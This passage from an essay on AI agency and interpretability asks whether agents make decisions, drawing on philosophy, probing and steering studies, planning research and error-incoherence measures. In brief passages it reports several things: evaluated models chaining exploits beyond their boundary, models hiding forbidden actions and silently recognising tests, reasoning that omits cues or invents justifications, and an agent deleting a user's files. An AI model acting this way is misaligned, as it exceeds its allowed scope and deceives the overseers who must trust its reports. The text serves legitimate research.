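List's main comparison is with companies. Economists explain the behaviour of firms by treating them as agents that pursue profit, and List thinks they could not explain it well otherwise. He argues that if an explanation requires a property, we are provisionally justified in thinking that the property is real, as we are with gravity. A company has no brain of its own, so if it can be an agent, lacking a brain does not disqualify a network. The argument will not persuade anyone who thinks that "Microsoft wants higher profits" is shorthand for what its managers want. A network has no members whose wishes such shorthand could refer to, although its designers and users have wishes.

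List's later paper on free will comes closer to the question of choice. It requires an intentional agent to have alternative possibilities and to control its actions through its intentional states. A state controls an action when it makes the difference to whether the action happens. When a committee member raises an arm to vote, the intention to vote yes makes the difference, because the arm would have stayed down without it and would still have gone up with it in similar circumstances. The exact pattern of firing neurons is too specific to make the difference, because a slightly different pattern would also have raised the arm.

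List argues that whether a system has alternatives depends on the level of description. When a network's sampling is switched off, its exact state may allow only one output, but what it believes and wants may allow several. Critics will probably object that the second description merely leaves out the details that determine the output. But if brains are deterministic, the same is true of people, so a critic who denies on this ground that networks make choices must also deny that people do.

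List denies that a chess computer makes choices, although it appears to satisfy all these conditions because it considers the legal moves and picks the one with the highest score. He finds it counterintuitive to say that the computer chooses, and its play can be explained equally well by a rule that takes each board position to the next, without mentioning choice. He excludes the thermostat for the same reason. But he concedes in a footnote that the rule may have to mention the scoring function, in which case the explanation would still, in effect, use the language of choice.

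On List's approach, a system could count as making choices if it were so complex that explaining it any other way was infeasible in practice. Oddly, if researchers worked out exactly how a network picks a folder to delete, the case for saying that it chooses might weaken, even though the network had not changed. List can reply that only the evidence would have changed. Still, opacity alone should count for very little. Nobody can predict a hurricane molecule by molecule, but attributing goals to it doesn't improve predictions either. An explanation in terms of reasons has to predict something, for example that the student's agent would not have deleted "thesis" if the disk had been half empty.

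### Learning to act for a result

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin looks at how a system came to behave as it does. He starts from Fred Dretske's view that agents learn to respond to their surroundings through internal states that indicate what is there. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets is an agent in this sense. So is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, since it learned to label pandas through some internal pattern that occurs with pictures of pandas. Butlin thinks this is the wrong result because AlexNet doesn't pursue anything. Its label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, so it could not have learned to give a label for the sake of what would follow.

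His contrasting example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It estimates a value Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action there, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose that picking up a key scores nothing but leads to a door, and that the system already values opening the door at 10. If γ is 0.9 and the estimate for picking up the key is still 0, the expression comes to 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate rises. Eventually the system will go for the key even if there is a coin worth 1 nearby. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and he argues that a system is an agent if it has learned to produce outputs in this way.

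A thermostat fails Butlin's test because it has learned nothing. A chess engine fails if programmers supplied its rules and its way of scoring positions, but one that learned to play through reinforcement learning should pass. Systems that no longer learn can still be agents, because their behaviour results from the right kind of training. A language model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent, because its outputs during training never affected its later inputs. Reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps seems to provide that connection, since the coding agent learned to list the folder for what this let it do later.

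Butlin accepts an awkward consequence of his view. Engineers could record what DQN does in every situation and train a second network to copy it. The copy would play just as well but would not be an agent, because its training was never sensitive to the results of its own actions. Companies do something similar when they train small language models on the outputs of larger ones. If the copy ended up with exactly the same parameters as the original, examining the two networks could not show which was the agent. How a system was trained may well matter to whether it has goals of its own. It is harder to believe that training history settles whether the student's agent weighed disk space against her need for the files, because that seems to depend on what happened during that run.

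DQN assigns a value to each action without representing what the action would bring about. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) grants such systems minimal agency, but suggests that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment can act for reasons. According to its abstract, *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) is stricter, and holds that any agency requires the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions.

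Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, doubts that searching ahead amounts to acting for reasons in the traditional sense. The motor system in a person's brain also calculates possible outcomes, but she can neither reflect on these calculations nor experience them, and they do not seem to be her reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine and revise, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether all of this is necessary. It probably isn't, because an experienced driver who signals before a turn has a reason to signal but seldom reflects on it.

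Acting for reasons is one of five dimensions along which Dung compares agents. The others are goal-directedness, autonomy, planning, and efficacy, which is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. A chess engine has goals in a minimal sense, because describing it as trying to capture a queen helps predict its moves, whereas a pocket calculator has none. A thermostat might just qualify as having a goal, since it keeps bringing a room back to the same temperature, but it would score close to zero on the other dimensions. An ordinary chatbot has little autonomy because it acts only when prompted, and little efficacy because it produces only text. Connecting it to a delete command greatly increases its efficacy but leaves its parameters unchanged, so it gets no better at weighing reasons.

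Computer scientists often use "agent" more loosely than this. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition by Kenton and colleagues, on which agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if they were aware that their decisions affected the world differently. A thermostat wired by mistake to a cooler would keep switching it on as the room got colder, so it would not count as an agent. A network that could be retrained, or that could detect an unexpected result and try something else, might count as one, but that would not show that it weighed anything.

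### Agency as a matter of interpretation or standing

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. On this view, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness" is a line that suits the character of a contrite assistant, and the chatbot need not feel remorse to say it, just as an actor need not feel remorse to deliver an apology. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then plays twenty questions with it. The chatbot can play the part of someone who has chosen an object without having settled on one. If the user reruns the final step, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

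Actors, however, choose how to play their parts, and a character that runs a working delete command really does delete files. We cannot tell from the metaphor whether anything in the network selects among the character's possible actions.

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that when a person and a language model exchange messages, only the person enforces standards of correctness, only people are accountable for the results, and the model's output has standing only if people take it up. On this view, an output can be wrong without being the model's mistake, because the model never committed to getting it right, and agentic AI is human agency that someone has delegated. In July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that models under evaluation had gone beyond their intended boundary by chaining together unforeseen exploits to reach a benchmark objective. Fenoglio holds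 that the models were carrying out a human objective without adequate supervision, and that they neither adopted a goal of their own nor became accountable for anything.

Fenoglio and Keshet both leave responsibility with people, but for different reasons. Keshet thinks that models lack certain internal states. Fenoglio discusses experiments in which models described tendencies that fine-tuning had given them, or reported, very unreliably, on changes that a researcher had made to their internal activity. Fenoglio accepts these results, which might seem to bear on whether a model can attribute actions to itself, but thinks they show nothing about standing. On Fenoglio's view, to participate in the practice of giving reasons is to be in a position where others can challenge and sanction you, and no amount of capability puts a model in that position.

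People can withhold a position from someone who ought to have it. Slave-holding societies denied enslaved people the standing to testify or make contracts, but enslaved people still made choices. So the ability to choose cannot depend on having a recognised position, although having one may affect who can be held to account. Fenoglio's account is more convincing as a theory of accountability, though it leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a recognised position. We cannot use it to determine whether a network compared two folders before deleting one.

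An emphasis on interpretation doesn't always favour the sceptic, either. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) write in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationists can attribute beliefs and desires to very simple creatures without assuming that those creatures are conscious or intelligent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference. The student's unlucky draw seems to be an example, since the verdict depended on where the agent ends and the sampling program begins. But once someone has fixed the frame, there can still be a right answer about what the system does.

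### Which disagreements are about facts

If researchers could explain everything that happened inside the student's agent, they would know which of the four histories had produced the deletion, and so whether the agent had compared any options. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, argues that if an account of agency relies on real internal representations, it should also require some unity of purpose. Whether the agent had that unity is also a factual question, at least once someone has said how much is enough. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, consider current methods of looking inside networks too fragile to settle such questions and want to ground the answers in behaviour, which is a disagreement about evidence.

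Other disagreements would remain even with a complete explanation of how the network works. Keshet could accept every finding and still deny that the agent's states meant anything to it. Butlin would need to see the training records, which contain facts about the network's past rather than its present state. Researchers could look for Dung's condition, reflection on one's reasons, but no experiment could show whether a decision requires it. For Fenoglio, nothing they found inside the network could give the agent standing. Programmers can know exactly how the chess engine works, so people who disagree about whether it chooses its moves may agree on all the facts about it and differ only over what choosing requires.

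## Can researchers find a decision by looking inside a network?

All four versions of the student's story end with the same command, so a researcher who wants to know which one happened has to look at what the network did beforehand. If she has access to the network, she can record every number it computes, but she can't read a decision in those numbers the way she could read a line of code. She can ask narrower questions, such as whether the numbers contain information about the coming action and whether changing them changes the action. Researchers have answered both questions for several networks, but they have much less evidence that any network compares options.

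### Training a probe

As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called activations. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one piece of information from them. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a file agent's activations, just before it starts writing, contain information about whether it will delete something. She runs the agent on a thousand requests, saves the activations from one layer at that moment, and labels each run 1 if the agent went on to delete a file and 0 if it did not. The simplest kind of probe then computes

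p = σ(w·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and p is the probe's estimate of the probability of a deletion. Training adjusts w to reduce a penalty, which is −log p for runs that ended in a deletion and −log(1 − p) for the others. The network's own weights don't change. For example, suppose there are only two activations, w is (2, −1) and x is (1.5, 0.5). Then w·x is 2.5 and p is about 0.92. The penalty is 0.08 if the agent deleted a file and 2.6 if it didn't.

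The researcher then tests the probe on runs left out of its training, because a large enough probe can memorise its training examples. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained four probes of increasing size to predict a model's final answer before the model had written any reasoning. As the probes grew, their accuracy rose from 30 to 96 per cent on the training examples but stayed between 16 and 19 per cent on new ones, which is about what guessing would achieve.

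Researchers often measure a probe's success by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen run with a deletion higher than a randomly chosen run without one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy can mislead when one outcome is rare. If the agent deletes files in 13 per cent of runs, a probe that always predicts no deletion is right 87 per cent of the time but has an AUROC of 0.5.

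A probe may achieve a high AUROC for a trivial reason. If every request in the deletion group contains the word "delete", the probe could succeed by detecting that word. Careful researchers therefore train a second probe on the request alone and check how much the activations improve the prediction.

### Steering

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses. To find out whether the information affects behaviour, researchers change the activations and see what happens, which they call steering. They average the activations over the runs that ended in the action, average them over the runs that did not, and subtract:

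v = μ₊ − μ₋

Researchers subtract the network's average activations in runs without an action from its average activations in runs with the action. During a new run, they add a multiple of this difference, v, to the network's activations, so that x becomes x + αv. A positive α pushes the network towards the action and a negative α pushes it away. Suppose the average is (3, 1) for runs in which an agent deletes a file and (1, 2) for runs in which it doesn't, so v is (2, −1). Adding v once to the "no deletion" average gives (3, 1), the "deletion" average. If the agent then deletes a file it would otherwise have left alone, the direction v has some influence on deletion.

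Any large enough change to a network's internal state might alter what it does, so researchers need a comparison, such as an equally large change in an unrelated direction. Even when a change in the right direction has the expected effect and the unrelated one does not, the network may never have reached the altered state on its own.

### Predicting a tool call before the reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used both methods on two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each model received a request and usually a list of tools, and either called a tool or replied without one. Probes predicted this choice before the models had written any reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both sets of test questions. The predictions got worse early in the reasoning and became almost perfect by its end. The first prediction matched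 the last more than 80 per cent of the time.

The researchers then steered each model towards and away from calling tools, using 100 held-out requests for each. According to the abstract, this reversed the behaviour in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the test. In the detailed results, the rates at the strongest setting range from 11 per cent, when they steered GLM away from calling tools on one test, to 79 per cent, when they steered it towards calling them on the other. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task did not reverse the behaviour in any case.

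One request was to play the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen wrote in its reasoning that the tool could not play music, and it told the user so. With steering, Qwen wrote the same thing in its reasoning but added that the user might want the song played anyway, and concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. Two other language models sorted the changes in the written reasoning into categories. On one of the tests, they agreed about 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen call a tool. In 53 of these, the new reasoning contained invented facts, settings or user wishes that supported the call.

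The steering experiment does not quite show that the model chooses first and makes up its reasons afterwards. The researchers computed the direction from activations before the reasoning, but they kept adding it while the model wrote, so it could have changed the reasoning, which could then have led to the tool call. Their results give some support to this reading. On one of the two tests, the strongest push towards tools changed Qwen's behaviour in 62 per cent of cases when the model wrote out its reasoning, but in only 29 per cent when it did not. If the reasoning did not affect the decision, it is not obvious why writing it out should make the model so much easier to steer, though a longer text also gives the push more time to work.

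On the four-part test, the study gives good evidence that something a probe can read before the reasoning starts influences the action. The agreement between the early and late predictions also suggests that the tendency usually lasts. But a probe that separates "tool" from "no tool" does not show that the network represents both as options, let alone that it compares them. The reflex in the student's story would produce the same results. A "disk full" message would shift the activations in some direction, a probe would find that direction, and pushing the activations along it would trigger deletions.

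### Why readable information is not yet a decision

A probe can predict a network's action even if the network did not choose it. The probe may be detecting a fact about the task, a tendency that later steps could still reverse, or just the next word.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of probes detecting a fact about the task. They had six models answer questions without tools, and labelled a tool as necessary wherever a model failed. Probes trained on 900 tasks predicted these labels from the models' activations before they answered, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96 on 2,250 new tasks. Some tasks needed arithmetic with numbers in the trillions, and others asked about invented people and events that no training data could contain.

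These labels record whether the model needed a tool, which often differed from whether it called one. With default settings, the smallest model made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks and the largest made 1,482, although the models could solve most of these tasks without help. Sun and colleagues then had a separate program read the probe and start the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Tool calls fell by 38 per cent and accuracy by only 1.7 per cent.

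So the networks contained information that would have been a good reason for or against calling a tool, but in ordinary use they often failed to act on it. Information that makes no difference to the outcome isn't functioning as a reason in the sense the test requires. The student's agent might likewise contain the information that "thesis" is her only copy and still delete the folder. A probe that found this information would not show that the agent had weighed it.

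The result also complicates the study by Esakkiraja and colleagues. Whether a model needs a tool often matches whether it will call one, so a probe trained to predict the call may partly be detecting the need. Finding cases where the two differ would help distinguish them, and Han and colleagues used this approach on a different pair.

### The next word or the final answer?

Suppose the student's agent writes, "The user may still need 'thesis', so I should delete 'thesis_old'." Just before it writes the name "thesis", its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe trained to identify the folder the agent has chosen to delete might detect "thesis" at that moment, even though the agent is about to rule it out.

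Han and colleagues tested for this by training the same kind of probe separately on two targets. At the point just before a model named a wrong candidate for the first time, before it had named the right one, one probe had to predict the candidate that the model was about to name and the other had to predict its final answer. They used reasoning puzzles with several possible answers and kept only the runs that ended correctly. With the model Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next mention was right 96.6 per cent of the time, against 23.4 per cent for guessing. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1 per cent of the time, against 18.6 per cent for guessing. To compare the two fairly, the researchers subtracted the guessing rate from each:

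(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

A gap of zero would mean that both targets were equally easy to read. Llama-3.1-8B showed a gap of 0.575 on the same puzzles.

The researchers also tested how well the probe could predict the final answer as the model approached the point in its conclusion where it wrote that answer. Sixteen tokens before that point, the probe did no better than chance. Its accuracy rose to 39 per cent four tokens before and 86 per cent one token before. Anyone who looked only at the last position could easily believe she had found a decision, when the probe might only have detected the word about to appear.

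A poor probe could also explain why the final answer was so hard to read. To check, the researchers added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. At a tenth of its full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy from 22.1 to 31.7 per cent, so the probe could detect at least this signal. The network could still have stored the answer very weakly, or in a form unlike the artificial signal.

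A further experiment by the same researchers had the opposite result. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with its reasoning mode on, and a more powerful kind of probe could read everything up to the current token. This time the final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention. At one layer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat its baseline by 23. The probe for the final answer did well even before the model had mentioned any option. It also followed the model's answer rather than the correct one. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, it predicted the model's answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct answer 12 per cent of the time.

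The two experiments differed in model, task, probe and positions, so nobody knows which difference reversed the result. Han and colleagues tried to find out by testing each of two models on the same two tasks, but some probes failed to train on the puzzles, and the comparison produced no usable statistics. They rightly do not treat those failures as evidence that the information was missing.

Their causal tests did not settle the matter either. They tried to steer the model towards a different candidate at the place where it wrote its final answer, but the answer did not change in any of 400 cases. This was meant to be the easy check that steering worked at all, so its failure means the experiment is not evidence for or against the probe. In an exploratory test, they replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with the activations just before another candidate's name. The model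 then named the other candidate 70 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when the replacement came from a random position in the same text. The final answer almost never changed. This fits the idea that what a model is about to mention is separate from what it will conclude, although the researchers had not set a threshold in advance for how small a change in the final answer would count as none. The 70 per cent is not very surprising because, as they point out, the activations just before a word have to carry what the model needs to produce it.

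For the four-part test, a probe has to rule out the possibility that it has found only an option or a first inclination. In the puzzles, the readable candidate was usually one the model later rejected, so it may at most be evidence that the network represents an option. In the multiple-choice experiment, the probe found something closer to the model's eventual answer, but that could equally be a first inclination that later reasoning happened to confirm.

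### A decision that forms late

Some tool calls are predictable from the start, but other actions seem to take shape only as the model reasons. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow group conversations and decide at various points whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was the right choice at about 13 per cent of these points, for example when the group had accepted a false claim.

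Before the model reasoned, a probe on its activations predicted its action with an AUROC of 0.664. A probe given only the text of the conversation reached 0.631, so the activations added very little. After the reasoning, the activation probe reached 0.976. The researchers also fine-tuned a version of the model to give its verdict immediately. In that version, a probe could predict the action with an AUROC of 0.997 as soon as the model had processed the conversation. Training can therefore change how early the action becomes readable, even when the underlying model and the task are the same.

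However, the late reading may just reflect text the model has already written. By the end of the reasoning, the model may have written something like "the group has the wrong deadline, so I should speak", and the activations will reflect that sentence. Mendi and Bent acknowledge this, and they tested separately whether the content of the reasoning mattered.

Cutting the reasoning short changed many of the model's decisions, but much of the effect came from disturbing the usual format. Replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more decisions. The disturbance pushed the model back towards how it behaved without reasoning, when it spoke at almost every opportunity. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning pulled the decisions back towards the original ones, so the content also had a modest effect.

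Changing the content of what the model had written changed what it did, which supports the requirement that the action depend on content. This is better evidence than a high AUROC that the model acted for a reason. It is less clear whether the network had compared speaking with staying silent, since it could mention both in its text and still follow a fixed routine. A single act of speaking is also weak evidence of whether a result would guide later behaviour.

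### Plans in a box-pushing game

The clearest evidence that a network considers what it could do comes from a much smaller system. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid with walls until each box is on a target. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so it helps to look ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error. Its designers had not given it a planning routine or a separate model of how the game works.

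The researchers trained a probe to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. A second probe made the same kind of prediction about the network's own movements. Each probe needed only 160 parameters, and both did far better than similar probes that were given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at the same time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

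In some examples, the arrows first traced an obvious short route that was blocked, then a longer one that worked. In others, the network swapped the targets it was going to push two boxes to. When the researchers made the network wait five moves before acting, the predicted routes became more accurate, as one would expect if it were still computing them.

Bush and colleagues then ran a causal test, using levels they had designed in which the network could take either a short route or a long one, and normally took the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the one for a direction of travel at the start of the long route. Depending on the layer and the type of level, the network followed the long route and solved the puzzle in 56 to 99 per cent of cases. Adding random directions of about the same size had the same result in 4 to 34 per cent.

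This network comes closer to passing the four-part test than the language models in the probing studies above. It represents routes it could take, sometimes more than one in succession for the same box. It replaces a blocked route with an open one, so feasibility seems to work as a reason. Changing the represented route changes the moves. The routes also guide behaviour over many moves, and in some examples the network adapts them when walls appear or disappear partway through a level.

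The evidence is weakest for the comparison between routes. It consists mostly of examples in which the arrows change in a sensible way. The intervention wrote a new route directly into the network, which shows that the route causes the moves, but not that comparing routes produced the route. A sceptic may also reply that the network now looks like the satellite navigation system, which passes the test too. Programmers wrote the navigation system's search, whereas this network learned its own in training. That difference would matter on Butlin's view, but for Keshet it would still leave open whether any of the routes meant anything to the network.

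### Planning a rhyme

Researchers can look for similar planning in a language model when it writes poetry, because a rhyming line is easier to write if the last word is settled early. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, found that Claude plans its rhyme words before it completes the line, as Esakkiraja and colleagues note in reviewing earlier work.

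In the best-known example, the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it". Before Claude 3.5 Haiku began the second line, its activations contained signals for both "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This meets two of the requirements fairly well, because the network represented more than one possible ending, and its representation of the eventual ending shaped the words leading up to it.

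It is harder to say what would count as the reason for preferring "rabbit". Both words rhyme, and one may have fitted the couplet's story better. If associations with the earlier words merely made one signal stronger than the other, the case would resemble the ranking of tokens in the unlucky draw, only several words ahead. To show that the model compared the two words, researchers would have to change something that favoured one of them, such as the carrot in the first line, and trace how the change affected the outcome.

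### Bundles of shortcuts

Behaviour that looks like planning may have a simpler explanation. Bush and colleagues took seriously the possibility that their network relied on learned rules of thumb, such as "if a box is beside a target, push it on". Enough such rules could solve many puzzles without the network considering any route, so good play alone would not have shown that it was planning.

Some skills do work in this piecemeal way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the sum, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ended in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the standard school method of carrying the one.

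Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied behaviour that seems more like a choice. They gave the same model 129 questions with two possible answers, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. One natural interpretation is that the model decided to mislead a dangerous user.

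The researchers traced the errors to attention, the mechanism by which a network passes information from one part of a text to another. Components that detect harm interacted with one associated with refusal and reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Turning down that refusal component brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. The original accuracy of 48.1 per cent also suggests that the model was not identifying the right answer and deliberately giving the other, since a system that did so would score close to zero rather than near chance. Goel and colleagues present this as preliminary work, but the mechanism looks more like the student's reflex than a comparison, because the harmful sentence triggers a change that reduces the right answer's influence on the output.

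The rhymes, the addition and the wrong answers all came from Claude 3.5 Haiku. A network can therefore look several words ahead in one task and rely on shortcuts in another, so the question of whether a model "makes decisions" may be too broad. The case of the student's folder depends on how the network produced that command, and evidence about its poetry would help little.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

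A model's written reasoning is the only apparent evidence most people have of what led to an action. Mendi and Bent summarise work by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which models followed misleading cues in a prompt but never mentioned them in their explanations. Other researchers cut short or corrupted a model's reasoning and found that the model sometimes still gave the same answer. Similarly, when the tool-calling model turned the volume up to 100, the push that the researchers had applied did not appear in its reasoning.

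Written reasoning can still drive a model's action when the model writes the reasoning first. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that control vehicles and robots from camera images. When they replaced a model's reasoning with an incorrect version but left the image unchanged, the model's score on a navigation task fell from 72.14 to 11.84 out of 100.

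Lin and colleagues also trained models to give the action first and the explanation afterwards, and these performed better. That order may be sensible for a robot, but it changes what an investigator can learn from the explanation. An explanation written after the action cannot have caused it, though it might still describe the cause correctly. The apologies Baude and Davidov received are explanations of this kind, because they came after the files were gone.

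Researchers have begun to translate activations directly into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. A description that leaves out too much makes the reconstruction worse, so the pair learns to include useful information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method to find cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, though it had written nothing about a test. They supported these findings with other techniques.

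Such a tool might one day produce the description "the user may still need this folder" from the activations just before a deletion. That would be better evidence than an apology, because it would come from the process that led to the deletion. But the tool is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, and its training does not directly reward true or understandable descriptions. An investigator would still have to check the description by steering, and to show that the thought counted for or against the deletion. The tool-necessity probes could not show this for the information they found.

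### Interpretability at the end of 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of networks by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Anthropic increasingly needs to investigate unwanted behaviour, including attempts by models to cover up things they were not allowed to do. According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking"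 when it acted.

Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where it could measure its progress. The two largest efforts of this kind have thus turned away from seeking a complete explanation, which would settle which of the student's four histories took place, though partial explanations may be enough for particular cases.

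Cammarata, who works at the company Goodfire, is less cautious about the larger aim. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. A famous neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and many people concluded that they would have to untangle a network before they could study it. Cammarata attributes much of the confusion to weak tools and fixable design problems in early networks. With ordinary design improvements, nearly all the neurons in the last layer of that model became easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and believes that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

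If that is right, researchers have a better starting point than they thought. They would still need to work out how the neurons combine to produce a particular action, just as someone can know every word in a contract without knowing what it commits her to. Tools for following the intermediate steps are also improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of a method for reading the concepts in a network's middle layers. The new version more reliably finds the concepts that the model uses on the way to an answer.

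To investigate the student's deletion with these methods, a researcher would rerun the agent from the moment before the command. She could look for signals representing "thesis", "thesis_old" and a question to the student, then weaken the signal for disk space and see whether the agent still deleted the folder. If it didn't, and if weakening unrelated signals made no difference, she would have evidence for the comparison. Each step is possible in principle with existing techniques, but requires access to the activations. Like most users of commercial models, the student doesn't have that access. She has only her request, the log of commands and the agent's apology, and could at best run the request again to see how often it goes wrong.

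## Can behaviour alone tell a blunder from a choice?

Suppose the student runs her request a hundred times on copies of her disk. If the deletion was an unlucky draw, the agent will delete the right folder about 97 times and "thesis" about three times. If it misread the path, reacted by reflex to the "disk full" message, or put disk space above her need for the files, it will probably delete "thesis" nearly every time. So she could identify an unlucky draw by repeating the request, but she couldn't distinguish between the other three explanations.

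### Splitting an error in two

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used repetition to ask how advanced AI is likely to fail. A system might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, or it might be a "hot mess" whose mistakes serve no goal at all. To measure this, they split a model's error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

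error-incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same error every time and approaches 1 as its errors lose any steady tendency.

The arithmetic is easiest with a score of 1 for a correct run and 0 for a wrong one. If an agent succeeds with probability p, its average score is p, so its bias is 1 − p. The variance is p(1 − p), and the two parts add up to the failure rate:

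(1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

Three invented agents show how the measure behaves.

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right half the time on every task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always right on half the tasks, always wrong on the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 99 per cent of the time on every task | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

The first two agents fail equally often, but only the second fails predictably. The third hardly ever fails, yet it has by far the highest error-incoherence. With this scoring, the error-incoherence on a single task is p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which equals p, the success rate. The student's unlucky draw would therefore score 0.97. A high score means only that an agent's failures, however few, do not form a steady pattern, so an agent with a high score is not necessarily erratic overall.

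### Longer reasoning and less consistent mistakes

Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models from the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. They used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about safety, and SWE-Bench, in which an agent fixes real software bugs. They usually ran each question at least 30 times with different random seeds. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt.

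For SWE-Bench, they scored each automatic test 1 or 0, as in the table, depending on whether the agent's code passed. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula based on the probabilities the model gave to the options. A model that keeps picking the same wrong option has high bias, while one that switches between options has high variance.

The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This could be because models reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers split the runs on each question at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer runs were about as accurate on average, but their errors were much less consistent. The same was true of SWE-Bench runs with more actions.

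Giving a model a larger reasoning budget had a different effect from letting it reason for longer by itself. The larger budgets made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a larger budget gives a model more chance to go back and correct itself, though the companies have not published how the budgets work.

On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were about as inconsistent or more so, although the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

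Averaging several answers from o4-mini also reduced variance, roughly in proportion to the number of answers, but left bias unchanged. This is useful for a science question, but an agent can't average irreversible actions, such as deleting a folder, as Hägele and colleagues also note. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for.

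### Does the measure support that forecast?

Critics objected most to the word "incoherent". In ordinary language, an incoherent agent is muddled or works against itself, but a model that gives one slightly wrong answer in a thousand runs can be highly "incoherent" by this measure. They also complained that the paper stressed cases where larger models did worse, although larger models were as consistent or more so in most comparisons. In response, the researchers revised their public summary to describe the relationship between incoherence and model size as inconsistent and to explain that the measure concerns the make-up of errors, not their number.

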